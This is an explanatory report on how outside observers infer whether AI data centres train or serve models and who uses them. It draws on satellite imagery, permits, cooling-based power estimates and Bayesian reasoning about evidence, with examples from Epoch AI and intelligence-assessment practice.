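# Inferring What an AI Facility or Deployment Is For from the Outside

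## What does it mean to know what an AI facility or deployment is for?

Modern AI runs in data centres, large buildings full of specialised chips that few people outside the operating company enter. Governments, researchers and journalists try to work out what these buildings do, and how organisations use the AI systems inside them, from satellite photographs, building permits, electricity figures, purchase records, contracts and job advertisements. An outside observer is anyone who judges a site or a system without the operator's cooperation, from a newspaper to an intelligence agency. This matters to governments because several proposals for controlling AI, in domestic law and by treaty, depend on being able to tell what a large stock of chips is doing.

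### Training and serving

Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of the largest sites, defines an AI data centre as one or more buildings close together that run hardware specialised for AI and have a common hardware owner or operator. It lists 96 such sites. Their capacity ranges from under 50 megawatts of IT power (the electricity available to the computing equipment, excluding cooling and other overheads) to over 1,000, about what a city like San Diego needs.

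The chips inside sit in cabinets called racks. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a standard Nvidia rack holds 72 chips and draws over 100 kilowatts, roughly ten times as much as a typical rack in a data centre that does no AI work. Fans alone cannot remove that much heat, so liquid flows through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, which carries it to cooling machines outside the building. Diesel generators provide backup power, and a substation usually connects the site to the grid.

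The chips do two broad kinds of work, training and serving. Training produces or improves an AI model. Serving, which the industry calls "inference", means running a finished model for users, for example to answer their questions or write their code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by over 100 independent experts, divides training into stages. During pre-training, developers feed a new model huge amounts of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training then refines the model. One of its main methods is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer rewards good attempts.

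The same chips can train models or run them, and operators switch them between the two. At Runway, an AI video company, customer demand peaks at about nine in the morning New York time and falls to less than half of that by evening. *Borrowing the Night* (Dorsey and Kafonek, 2026) describes the software that gives the spare chips to the company's researchers overnight and takes them back before the morning peak. Each transfer takes 20 to 60 minutes. In reinforcement learning, a single chip can switch between the two kinds of work. Under the scheme in *TIDE* (2026), every chip holds one program for running the model and another for training it, and one is inactive while the other runs.

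Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ROSE*, ran training and serving on the same chips at once. Reinforcement learning consists mostly of the model making attempts at tasks, which is the same sort of computation as serving. This stage took over 70% of the training time in their measurements on two small models. When they replayed a day of real customer requests, the serving chips used on average only 18.9% of their computing power, so they ran the attempts in the gaps between requests. Their tests used at most 64 serving chips, far fewer than a real site has, but the researchers work at Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, and Alibaba has good reason to want the method at scale.

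A pre-training run that occupies a hundred thousand chips for two months is very different from answering customers' questions, and much AI regulation depends on the difference. Peter Hoeschele, who runs the team behind OpenAI's Stargate data centres, has told an audience that the company's models are more or less constantly in training. "Let's stop talking about training versus inference," he said, as Muppidi reported in *OpenAI Executive Explains the Insatiable Appetite For AI Chips*. For an outside observer, that probably goes too far. But nobody can tell from the hardware which of the two a facility is doing, and the answer may change within a day.

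### Five questions about one site

Someone who asks what a site is for is really asking several things at once:

1. Is it an AI site?
2. How large is it?
3. Who owns it, and who uses it?
4. What work does it do?
5. To what end?

A satellite photograph might show a long, low building on a cleared field outside a small town, with rows of cooling machines along its walls, a line of generators and a substation. An observer who knows the pattern would conclude that it is a data centre, and probably one for AI, because it has so much cooling for its floor area. The observer still wouldn't know how many chips are inside.

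Suppose the observer then counts the cooling machines and estimates that the site has 150 megawatts of IT power. Its compute, or computing capacity, still depends on which chips the owner bought. Analysts usually measure compute in equivalents of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), an H100 accounts for about 1,450 watts of a site's IT power, while the newer GB200 accounts for about 2,090 and does the work of two and a half H100s. So a 150-megawatt site could have about 100,000 H100-equivalents if it uses H100s, or about 180,000 if it uses GB200s.

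A site's size also doesn't identify its user. A permit may name a company, but that company is normally the owner, and the user may be someone else. Cloud companies own virtually all the compute used by OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers. Epoch AI acknowledges in its *Methodology* that even after a perfect analysis of a site, it sometimes cannot tell who uses the site or how much of it they use. Based on widespread reports, it presumes that Anthropic is the sole or main user of the Amazon campus at New Carlisle, Indiana. It is less sure about an Amazon site in Mississippi.

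Suppose a journalist establishes that the site's user is a well-known AI developer. Such firms both train models and serve them, so knowing who the user is reveals little about the work done there. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, write of a "large leap" from finding a data centre to determining its use. If a former employee then lets slip that the site trains models, the observer knows what work it does but still not the purpose, because the finished model could be a general assistant or a tool for breaking into other people's computers.

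Outsiders may not learn the answers in this order. For example, OpenAI has disclosed that its total capacity was about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, so they can know the user and the size without knowing any addresses.

They can also go out of date while the building stays the same. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, built a data centre named Colossus 1. SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026) announced on 6 May that Anthropic, a competitor, would get access to the site and its roughly 220,000 chips, and that Anthropic planned to use them to expand capacity for its paying subscribers. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) added that Anthropic was taking the entire site within the month, while xAI would continue at a separate site, Colossus 2. Two weeks later, SpaceX's securities filing, quoted by the software developer and blogger Simon Willison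 (2026), described agreements that covered both sites and that either party could end on 90 days' notice. In a single month, with no need to change its cooling or power equipment, Colossus 1 changed users and probably changed work. The published account of which buildings Anthropic was using also changed.

### Capability, intent and deployment

Capability is what a site or system could do, while intent is what the people who control it plan to do with it. Buildings, chips and power lines are mostly evidence of capability, which does little to distinguish one AI site from another. SpaceXAI, for example, advertised Colossus 1 as suited to training, inference and scientific simulation. Nearly every large AI site in the world can train a large model, so that ability alone is a poor warning sign.

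Intent would separate the cases, but it is harder to observe and quicker to change. A correct account of what one building is used for can also leave out most of what the building makes possible. Even if Anthropic uses Colossus 1 only to serve subscribers, doing so frees chips elsewhere that the company can use for training.

Lawmakers can get around this difficulty by treating purpose as whatever the maker has written down. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which contains the definitions in the European Union's AI Act, defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. This works tolerably for a product with a manual and a narrow job, but less well for what the Act calls a general-purpose AI system, which by definition can serve a variety of purposes. For an outside observer, the written purpose is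 one more piece of evidence from an interested party.

The Act's rules on purpose apply mainly to deployments. A facility is a place, while a deployment is a model that an organisation has put to use, such as a customer-service chatbot that a bank runs on a model rented from an AI developer. The bank is the "deployer", the body that uses the system under its own authority. Its chatbot may run in several data centres, each of which may serve thousands of other deployments. A photograph of a data centre's roof therefore reveals almost nothing about what the chatbot does. Contracts, accounts from users and the chatbot's behaviour are much more useful evidence.

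Some deployments have no outside users. AI companies use their own models internally, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts these among the systems that the public and policymakers know least about. Baker and colleagues warn that testing the products a company sells would not reveal its internal deployments.

### Who is looking, and how they go wrong

What observers can learn depends heavily on what information they can get. Researchers and reporters work from public sources: commercial satellite images, permits in online databases, company statements, and the news. Anyone can check their reasoning, but they see only what someone has published or what is visible from above. As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its list covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%.

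National intelligence agencies can recruit insiders, intercept communications and break into networks. They have the best chance of any outside observer of learning intent directly, because people discuss plans in messages and conversations before anything is built. However, Baker and colleagues note that other parties find it hard to verify what an agency reports. A government that cannot show how it knows something may therefore fail to convince others.

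A regulator is somewhere in between. It can require the operator to provide documents. An air-quality office learns how many generators a site has and how large they are, and an energy regulator with access to a meter could see how much electricity the site draws each hour. That information is often more exact than anything satellites can see. But these offices collect it for their own purposes, and an official checking diesel fumes does not ask which model the chips are training. A regulator also can't compel operators outside its jurisdiction.

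An observer in any of these positions can raise a false alarm, by judging that the feared activity is going on when it is not, or miss the activity when it is going on. In 2002, American analysts raised a false alarm over aluminium tubes that Iraq was buying. They thought the tubes were parts for uranium centrifuges, but the tubes were for artillery rockets. A miss can happen without any misreading, because the observer may never have looked at the right building.

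With the same evidence, lowering the threshold for suspicion reduces misses but increases false alarms. Only better evidence reduces both. Where to set the threshold depends on the consequences of the judgement. A newspaper that names the wrong company can print a correction, but two governments that abandon an agreement because each wrongly believes the other has cheated cannot easily restore it.

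### Where oversight needs an answer

Overseers want to know, among other things, whether a developer is carrying out an undeclared training run. Under the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model meets a compute threshold or the provider learns that it will. The law firm Steptoe gives the threshold as 10²⁵ operations in total across training.

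An H100 can perform at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. The imagined site, with 100,000 H100-equivalents, could pass the threshold in about 14 hours at full speed, or in under two days at a third of full speed. It could therefore do so in one weekend and still serve customers all year. Today's largest runs are far bigger, which makes them easier to notice. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which would take the same site almost three months at that slower speed.

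A run can also be split across several sites. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect that a state trying to evade a ban would spread the work over many modest sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each. An observer could then judge each site correctly and still fail to detect the run.

Another worry is whether a developer or country is keeping a promised pause. Baker and colleagues include halts among the rules that states might agree on. These would bar further development or large-scale deployment of a model while it poses unmanageable security risks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would prohibit certain training runs altogether and check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers, among other means. A pause in training is hard to confirm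 from outside because the facility can keep serving customers, which still produces heat and uses power. A clear sighting of a forbidden run would prove a breach, but even a long watch without one proves rather little, particularly if reinforcement learning can be hidden in the gaps between customers' requests.

The remaining case is whether a deployed system serves a use that the law forbids. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the Act now bans AI systems whose intended purpose is to generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. It also bans systems for which such output is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, if the provider has not taken adequate safety measures. Providers had to comply by 2 December 2026. Under the second ban, an enforcer does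 not have to establish what the provider intended, which is the hardest part of the problem, because an investigator can test whether the system repeatedly produces the material.

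## How much should one observation change a judgement of purpose?

An investigator can test a chatbot by asking it for forbidden material, but has no similar test for whether a data centre trains models. They have to infer this from evidence that training would make more or less likely, such as a news report or the building's electricity use, and decide how much each piece should count.

### Bayes' rule

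Probability theory has an exact rule for this, called Bayes' rule, which is simplest when stated in odds. Odds compare two explanations. If an observer thinks a site is four times as likely to serve customers as to train models, the odds of training are 1:4, which is a probability of 20%. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the observation, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if one explanation is true, divided by its probability if the rival explanation is true.

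Suppose a feature turns up at 60% of training sites and 20% of serving sites. Its likelihood ratio is 3, so an observer who sees it should raise the odds that the site is for training from 1:4 to 3:4. If the feature also turned up at 60% of serving sites, the ratio would be 1 and the odds would stay at 1:4.

An observation should change a judgement of purpose only if it is more probable under one explanation than another, so it isn't enough to ask whether a building looks like a training site. A substation, a row of generators and heavy cooling fit a serving site as well as a training site, so they don't change the odds between the two, however many photographs show them. But heavy cooling is far more probable at an AI data centre than at a warehouse, so the same photograph could be strong evidence that the building is an AI site.

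### Searching two thousand buildings

Suppose a government is looking for undeclared AI data centres in a region with 2,000 large industrial buildings, 4 of which are undeclared AI data centres. All the numbers here are invented. Analysts have a signature, perhaps a pattern of cooling machines and generators, that catches 90% of the AI data centres and wrongly flags 2% of the other buildings.

On average it flags 3.6 of the 4 real sites and 2% of the other 1,996 buildings, which is about 40. Any one of the roughly 44 buildings on the analysts' list therefore has about an 8% chance of being an AI data centre. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The prior odds are 4:1,996, or 1:499, and the likelihood ratio is 90% divided by 2%, or 45, so the posterior odds are 45:499, or about 1:11.

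A flag from the signature multiplied the odds that a building was an AI data centre by 45, but such sites were so rare that the odds were still low. The base rate, meaning how common such sites are before anyone looks at a particular building, matters as much as the quality of the signature.

Making the signature catch every real site would raise the chance that a flagged building is real only from 8% to 9%. Cutting the false-flag rate from 2% to 0.2% would raise it to 47%. To improve a search like this, analysts should probably put most of their effort into learning what innocent buildings look like.

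They could also apply a second signature of the same quality to the 44 buildings. If its mistakes were independent of the first signature's, about 4 buildings would remain, about 3 of them real. That independence is doubtful, because a cold-storage warehouse that wrongly passes one test of cooling equipment will probably pass another.

Although each flagged building has only an 8% chance of being a real site, the list works well for choosing which buildings to examine more closely. It cuts 2,000 buildings down to 44 and misses, on average, less than one real site. But if the analysts accused the owners of all 44, about 40 of the accusations would be false.

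### One site and three clues

In another example with invented numbers, everyone agrees that a site is an AI data centre, but an observer wants to know whether it mainly trains models or mainly serves them. The observer starts with odds of 1:4 for training.

A satellite photograph shows heavy cooling and many generators, and this has a ratio of 1. An industry newsletter lists the site as a training site, but the observer doesn't much trust the newsletter and gives this a ratio of 1.5. Then a newspaper quotes an unnamed contractor who says the building is for training. Contractors sometimes know and sometimes repeat rumours, so the observer gives this a ratio of 2.

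Multiplying the ratios gives 3, which raises the odds of training to 3:4, a probability of about 43%. Serving is still more likely, even though every clue fits training. To be 95% sure of training, the observer would need evidence that is, in total, 76 times as probable at a training site as at a serving site.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the clues are independent, meaning that once the site's real use is fixed, seeing one clue doesn't make the other any more likely. If the newsletter's writer got the idea from the newspaper article, the newsletter would have listed the site as a training site whether or not the contractor was right, so it adds no evidence. Its ratio drops from 1.5 to 1, and the probability falls from 43% to 33%. If the writer had read the article but also made some calls, the ratio would be between 1 and 1.5. The problem can be much worse with famous sites, because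 fifty articles that all repeat one contractor's claim provide no more evidence than the claim itself.

Observers need evidence that could have conflicted with what they already have. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 in two ways. The electrical capacity OpenAI had disclosed implied about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, and reports of its spending on cloud computing implied 1.64 million. The first method depends on assumptions about chip types and the second on assumptions about rental prices, so their agreement is some evidence that the estimates are right. It is weaker evidence than it appears if both figures trace back to OpenAI's own accounts, as they probably do. For the end of 2024, the same two methods gave about 384,000 and 506,000.

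The evidence on Anthropic's capacity conflicted. An OpenAI memo to investors implied that Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, while reported cloud spending suggested about 42%. Epoch AI kept the memo's figure but widened the error range because the memo came from a rival. It also checked the result against satellite evidence, which doesn't depend on OpenAI's claims. The Amazon campuses that Anthropic is thought to use pointed to at least 500,000 H100-equivalents in Amazon chips alone.

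### Where the starting odds come from

The 1:4 odds were an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on them. An observer could instead base the odds on how AI developers generally divide their compute.

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training in 2024 and about $2 billion on serving. The estimate is based on documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter was a projection. It also omits the chips that Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models in its own products, so the odds that a Microsoft building is for serving should be higher than these figures imply.

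That estimate is already out of date. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used roughly half its compute in 2025 for research and training and half for serving customers. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion on research and training and $2.7 billion on serving. Downing (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic's compute bill was $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, and that less than a third of it went to serving customers. So OpenAI's share for research and training fell, while Anthropic's seems to have risen.

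"Research and training" is also a broad category. Epoch AI found that only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and training compute in 2024 went to the final runs that produced released models. The rest went to experiments, generating artificial training data and other research. An overseer should therefore start with much lower odds that a site is hosting one enormous training run than that it does any development work.

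The table applies the same three clues, with their combined ratio of 3, to each of these starting points.

| Starting point | Prior odds | Probability after the clues |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed in the example | 1:4 | 43% |
| OpenAI in 2025, research and training against serving | about 1:1 | 75% |
| Anthropic in 2025, research and training against serving | about 3:2 | 82% |
| OpenAI in 2024, research and training against serving | about 5:2 | 88% |
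| OpenAI in 2024, final training runs against everything else | about 1:13 | 19% |

The choice of starting point changes the odds more than any of the clues did. Using OpenAI's 2024 split when the 2025 split is the right one multiplies the odds by 2.5, more than the observer allowed for the contractor. The last row is also generous, because a contractor who says "training" may well mean experiments.

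These figures are shares of spending, but the observer wants to know about a particular site. If OpenAI spends half its compute on each kind of work, half its sites might do nothing but training, or every site might do both. The second possibility seems closer to the truth, because chips switch easily between the two. In that case, the observer would do better to ask how much of a site's compute goes to training over a given month than whether the site trains models.

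This also assumes that the observer knows who uses the site. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Google said that about half of its AI compute that year went to its cloud business, which mostly serves other companies. Epoch AI notes that some industry analysts guessed in mid-2025 that 50% to 60% of Meta's AI chips went to the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see. Training a leading model is therefore one of several common explanations for a large AI site with no known user, and odds of 1:4 look reasonable or even a bit high.

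The search example has no good base rate, because nobody has a count of undeclared sites. An observer can at best set an upper limit. A country can't fill more sites than its chip supply allows, so an estimate of the chips it has bought, minus those in known sites, limits what is left to find. That limit may be high, because Epoch AI's list covers about half of the world's compute, and most of the rest is presumably in ordinary sites that nobody has mapped.

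### When the evidence is missing or staged

Finding nothing is also evidence, and it is stronger when the search was more likely to detect a real site. In the search example, the signature is absent at 10% of the real sites and 98% of the others. Not finding it therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 0.1, which lowers the chance that a building is an undeclared site from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 4,900. If the signature appeared at only 30% of the real sites, the ratio would be about 0.7, and not finding it would mean very little.

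If an operator hides training in the gaps between customers' requests, the likelihood ratio stays close to 1 however long observers watch, because they will miss the training next month for the same reason they missed it last month.

The rule also implies that if finding a clue would raise the probability of training, failing to find it must lower that probability, at least slightly. Analysts who already suspect a site sometimes treat an absence as proof that the operator hides things well. Good concealment is a reason to move the absence's likelihood ratio closer to 1, but not to count the absence as evidence of training. An absence is evidence of training only when operators who aren't training would normally show the missing thing. If every other data centre in a region advertises for customers and one doesn't, the missing advertisement is evidence of training. But then an advertisement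 from that site would have been evidence against training, and the analyst should be willing to say so beforehand.

Operators can also produce evidence on purpose. Suppose 80% of serving sites put out a press release about the customers they will serve, and only 10% of honestly described training sites do, so that such a release favours serving by a ratio of 8. If a quarter of the companies with training sites would lie, and would issue the release as often as serving sites do, the share of training sites with a release rises to 27.5% and the ratio falls to about 3. If all of them would lie, the ratio is 1. An overseer looking for secret training runs is dealing almost entirely with operators who would lie, so their statements should count for almost nothing, though the same release might be good evidence for a market analyst.

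The possibility of deception lowers the likelihood ratio less when the evidence is expensive to fake. Anyone can write a press release, but a company that wants a site to appear to draw 150 megawatts has to buy equipment that uses that much power.

### Probability and confidence

The observer of the single site now has to report the 43% estimate. Intelligence agencies mostly report probabilities in words, each of which stands for a range. The American scale is in *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies. The British scale, the Probability Yardstick, is in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

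| US term | US range | UK term | UK range (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | up to 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
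| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% and over |

A 43% chance that the site trains models is "unlikely" on the American scale but a "realistic possibility" on the British one, which sounds more alarming. If the newsletter turns out to have copied the newspaper and the figure drops to 33%, the British term changes to "unlikely" and the American one stays the same. An analyst can avoid these discrepancies by giving the number. The British guidance prefers words because numbers can make a judgement look more precise than it is. That's a fair worry, but a range such as "30% to 50%" would deal with it.

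The 43% figure also doesn't show how little evidence supports it. Two of the three clues were weak, the third was worthless, and the starting odds were a guess. Another observer might reach 43% after months of careful work. The two estimates would differ in analytic confidence, which is how sound the evidence and reasoning are, while the probability is how likely the judgement is to be true. British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, based on their information, how rigorously they examined it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, so that readers don't confuse them.

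Intelligence estimates have often expressed uncertainty unclearly. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2012) examined the 2007 American estimate of Iran's nuclear programme. Its opening pages explained the difference between likelihood and confidence, but its main judgements used "confidence" 19 times to mean likelihood and never gave both for the same judgement. They also reviewed 379 declassified American estimates from 1964 to 1994. Only 16 expressed probability in numbers, even counting phrases like "close to even". Only one gave numerical probabilities for more than two possible outcomes, which they think analysts should normally do. For the data centre, that would mean giving one probability for training, one for serving, and one for uses nobody has thought of.

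The American rules have not fixed the problem. According to a 2024 paper from the National Intelligence University, which trains US intelligence staff, Directive 203 never defined the confidence levels. When agencies filled the gap, all of them looked mainly at the quality of sources, but only some considered whether somebody might be deceiving them. This matters for sites whose operators have a motive to stage evidence, because two agencies could report "moderate confidence" in the same judgement when only one had considered whether the evidence was planted.

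It generally makes sense to call something almost certain while having low confidence in that judgement. If one of the 2,000 industrial buildings is picked at random, it is almost certainly not an undeclared AI data centre, because 1,996 of them are not. But an observer who hasn't looked at the building knows nothing about it in particular, and should say that the judgement rests entirely on the base rate. The same paper treats some combinations of likelihood and confidence as nonsense, such as an analyst saying that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow but having low confidence in that judgement. That does sound absurd for an invasion.

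Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, make the same point with a doctor who tells a patient that a rare disease is very unlikely before running any tests. They think "confidence" mixes up three things that analysts should report separately:

- **Reliability of the evidence.** This is how far the judgement depends on evidence about the particular case, as opposed to the starting odds. For the single site it is low, since a change of starting odds from 1:4 to 1:1 moves the answer from 43% to 75%.
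- **Range of reasonable opinion.** If sensible people could give the newsletter and the contractor any ratio between 1 and 3, the answer could be anything from 20% to 69%, even with the starting odds fixed.
- **Responsiveness to new information.** This is how much the judgement would probably change with more work. A conversation with a former employee might settle the matter next week, or there may be nobody to ask.

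In 2007 Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, briefed President Bush on a reactor Syria was building at al-Kibar. Hayden was sure it was part of a weapons programme. But the CIA had found no plant for extracting plutonium and no sign of work on a bomb, so he told the president, "I can only give this to you with low confidence." Bush decided not to strike. The reactor was also years from producing material for a weapon, so Bush lost little by waiting to learn more.

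The search for Osama bin Laden led to the opposite decision, although on probability and reliability alone the case for acting was weaker than at al-Kibar. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance that he was living in a compound at Abbottabad in Pakistan at 95%, while the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, put it at 60%. The evidence was circumstantial, but by the spring of 2011 officials had run out of practical ways to learn more, and each week of delay raised the risk that the people inside would notice or leave. President Obama ordered the raid.

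To find out whether officials can use these distinctions, Friedman and Zeckhauser surveyed 223 military officers and civilian officials at the National War College. Each read about a proposed hostage rescue, a drone strike and a restriction on air travel. The researchers randomly varied the stated probability by 15 percentage points, along with each of the three elements of confidence. Support for acting rose when analysts disagreed less and when there was less prospect of learning more. It also seemed to rise when the evidence was more reliable, though that effect narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). The prospect of learning more had its largest effect on whether the officials wanted to wait, as one would hope.

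The study used short fictional scenarios, so it shows that officials notice the distinctions when someone spells them out, but it can't show that their decisions improve. One result does bear on oversight. Officials were more willing to delay when analysts disagreed with one another (5.0 on a seven-point scale, against 4.3 when they didn't), even though the analysts said further work was unlikely to change their view.

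## What do buildings, cooling and power equipment show?

The imaginary observer could not tell training from serving in a satellite photograph. Photographs are more useful for the first two of the five questions, whether a building is an AI site and how large it is. The research firm SemiAnalysis sells estimates of this kind to companies but keeps its model private. Epoch AI publishes its method and some of its mistakes.

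### Finding a site

Epoch AI's researchers usually hear about a site before they look for it, from a company announcement, a news story, social media or someone else's database. After the *New York Times* alerted them to Amazon data centres in Mississippi, they scanned satellite images of Madison County and noticed a large patch of freshly cleared land. The buildings on it matched an Amazon data centre they had already identified in Indiana. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus site in an Ohio business park, they also found Amazon and Microsoft data centres. If the images don't help, they search for documents such as permit applications, which often give an exact address.

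Identifying a data centre is much easier when a news report has named the company and the county than in the search through 2,000 industrial buildings, because any large new building in that county is already more likely to be the data centre. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a trained imagery analyst cautions that searching from scratch may fail even for the largest sites, because the buildings can look too generic. Scher and Thiergart also expect satellites to have trouble telling data centres from other industrial buildings, though they think cooling equipment may help.

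An observer who searches from scratch will probably miss small sites first. Clymer's 2025 classifier for spotting data centres, which *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) discusses, missed four, all with a capacity of 3.2 megawatts or less. This suggests that such a search is more likely to find a 150-megawatt site than the 5,000-chip sites over which a cheating state might spread its training. A site of 5,000 H100s would need only about 7 megawatts and could fit inside an existing office or factory building with few outward signs.

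### Telling AI sites from their lookalikes

Once the researchers have a candidate building, they look for cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation, which together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or a factory. From above, the cooling equipment looks like rectangular units with fans on top, on the roof or along the walls, and the generators look like rows of smaller boxes without fans. A substation in the United States usually looks like a grey slab covered in boxes and cables, but operators in China and the United Arab Emirates often put it indoors. A warehouse of the same size mostly has lorries and loading bays around its edges.

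The building's shell is a much poorer guide to what a facility is for. One of the buildings at Colossus 2 used to be a logistics warehouse, according to Cleanview, which tracks energy projects. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reported that Meta runs part of Prometheus in weatherproof tents. Huawei's largest data centre, in the Chinese province of Guizhou, looks like a small European town with a clock tower and an arched bridge. The Star's *China goes rural with data centres in quest to power AI* (2026) described a low, permanent hum as the clue that it was a data centre.

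Ordinary data centres, which store files and run websites, also have fans, generators and substations, but an AI site has far more cooling for its size. Cottier and Bye (2026) used this difference in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* to examine another Huawei campus, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Its three zones contain nearly identical three-storey buildings. In the South zone, cooling equipment crowds the roofs. In the North zone, one building has three cooling towers and a few small chillers, and its neighbour has no visible cooling. The equipment hadn't changed for at least six months, so unfinished construction is an unlikely explanation. Cottier and Bye left the North zone out of their count of AI buildings.

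Cryptocurrency mines are harder to rule out. A mine uses specialised computers to earn digital currency by running calculations, so it too needs a large power supply and gives off a lot of heat. That is a problem for thermal imaging, which *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) called particularly promising for finding concealed data centres. SatVu, a London company that photographs heat from orbit, released an image of a cryptocurrency mine in Rockdale, Texas, to show investors what it could tell them about data centres, according to Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*. The mine is the largest in the United States, according to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*.

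SatVu's thermal images have a resolution of 3.5 metres and can show when a building's cooling starts up or a substation begins to warm. They are useful for checking whether a known site is running, but are much weaker evidence of what an unknown site is, because many other industrial sites also give off heat. DataCentreNews UK reported that SatVu hopes to use the same technique to monitor blast furnaces and cement kilns.

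Backup generators might help distinguish an AI site from a cryptocurrency mine, because a miner loses only some income in a power cut and so has less reason to pay for them. But Epoch AI has found that the largest AI sites increasingly have far less backup power than their peak demand, so this clue is getting weaker.

Observers can also misread a structure by fitting it to what they know of a company's plans. In October 2013, reporters linked Google to a four-storey structure of shipping containers on a barge in San Francisco Bay. Google held a patent on floating data centres, and the technology site CNET suggested that the barge might be one, which other outlets repeated. In November, Google said that it was considering using the barge as an interactive space for learning about new technology. The containers and the secrecy would have suited many projects, and the patent showed only that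 Google had once thought of the idea.

### From fans to megawatts

Nearly all the electricity that a computer uses turns into heat, so a data centre's cooling equipment has to be able to remove about as much power as the computers draw. Epoch AI collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and found that their capacity is closely related to things an observer can see from above, such as the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space the unit takes up. An analyst identifies the type of cooling unit, counts the units and their fans, and estimates the capacity of each unit from that relationship. The next step is:

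IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The formula includes overhead because the cooling also removes heat from power supplies and lighting. To get the whole site's peak demand, the analyst multiplies IT power, normally by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else. Counting the fans on each cooling unit requires images with a resolution of about 30 centimetres per pixel or better. The free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite have a resolution of 10 metres per pixel, which is enough only to see land clearance and new buildings.

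One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimates 210.5 megawatts of cooling from these figures. A permit document lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute through the towers, which is about 212 megawatts by the industry's standard conversions.

The match is impressive, but it confirms only the cooling capacity. At Google's usual overhead, 210 megawatts of cooling should be enough for at least 175 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI's directory entry for the site, *Google Omaha*, lists 79 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI doesn't reconcile the two figures. Google may have installed a lot of spare cooling, in which case an observer with only the photograph would overestimate the building's IT power by more than a factor of two.

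Air-quality permits provide a separate estimate of a data centre's peak power. Diesel generators pollute the air, so an American data centre normally needs a permit, which lists the number and size of its generators. Operators often buy enough generators to run the whole site at its peak, but some buy far fewer. Permits also describe plans, which can change. When Microsoft paused work on the second phase of its Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin in January 2025, a photograph of the idle site was better evidence of the schedule than the permits. Many governments outside the United States don't publish such documents.

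When several kinds of evidence exist, the researchers compare them. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, they had six estimates of total power per building, some from direct reports of capacity and others from their cooling and chip models. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and they settled on 147.

### From megawatts to chips

Epoch AI then divides IT power by the power each chip needs to estimate the number of chips, as in the earlier example of the 150-megawatt site. For an H100, it uses about twice the chip's 700-watt rating, to include the chip's share of server and network power. It usually infers the type of chip from what the owner was buying at the time, assuming chips go into use about three months after their sale.

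The cooling equipment on the four completed AI buildings at Horinger implied 286 megawatts of IT power. Three of these buildings were running by August 2026. Their racks are probably not all full, so Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* multiplies the three buildings' capacity by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the surrounding development zone, to get 170 megawatts.

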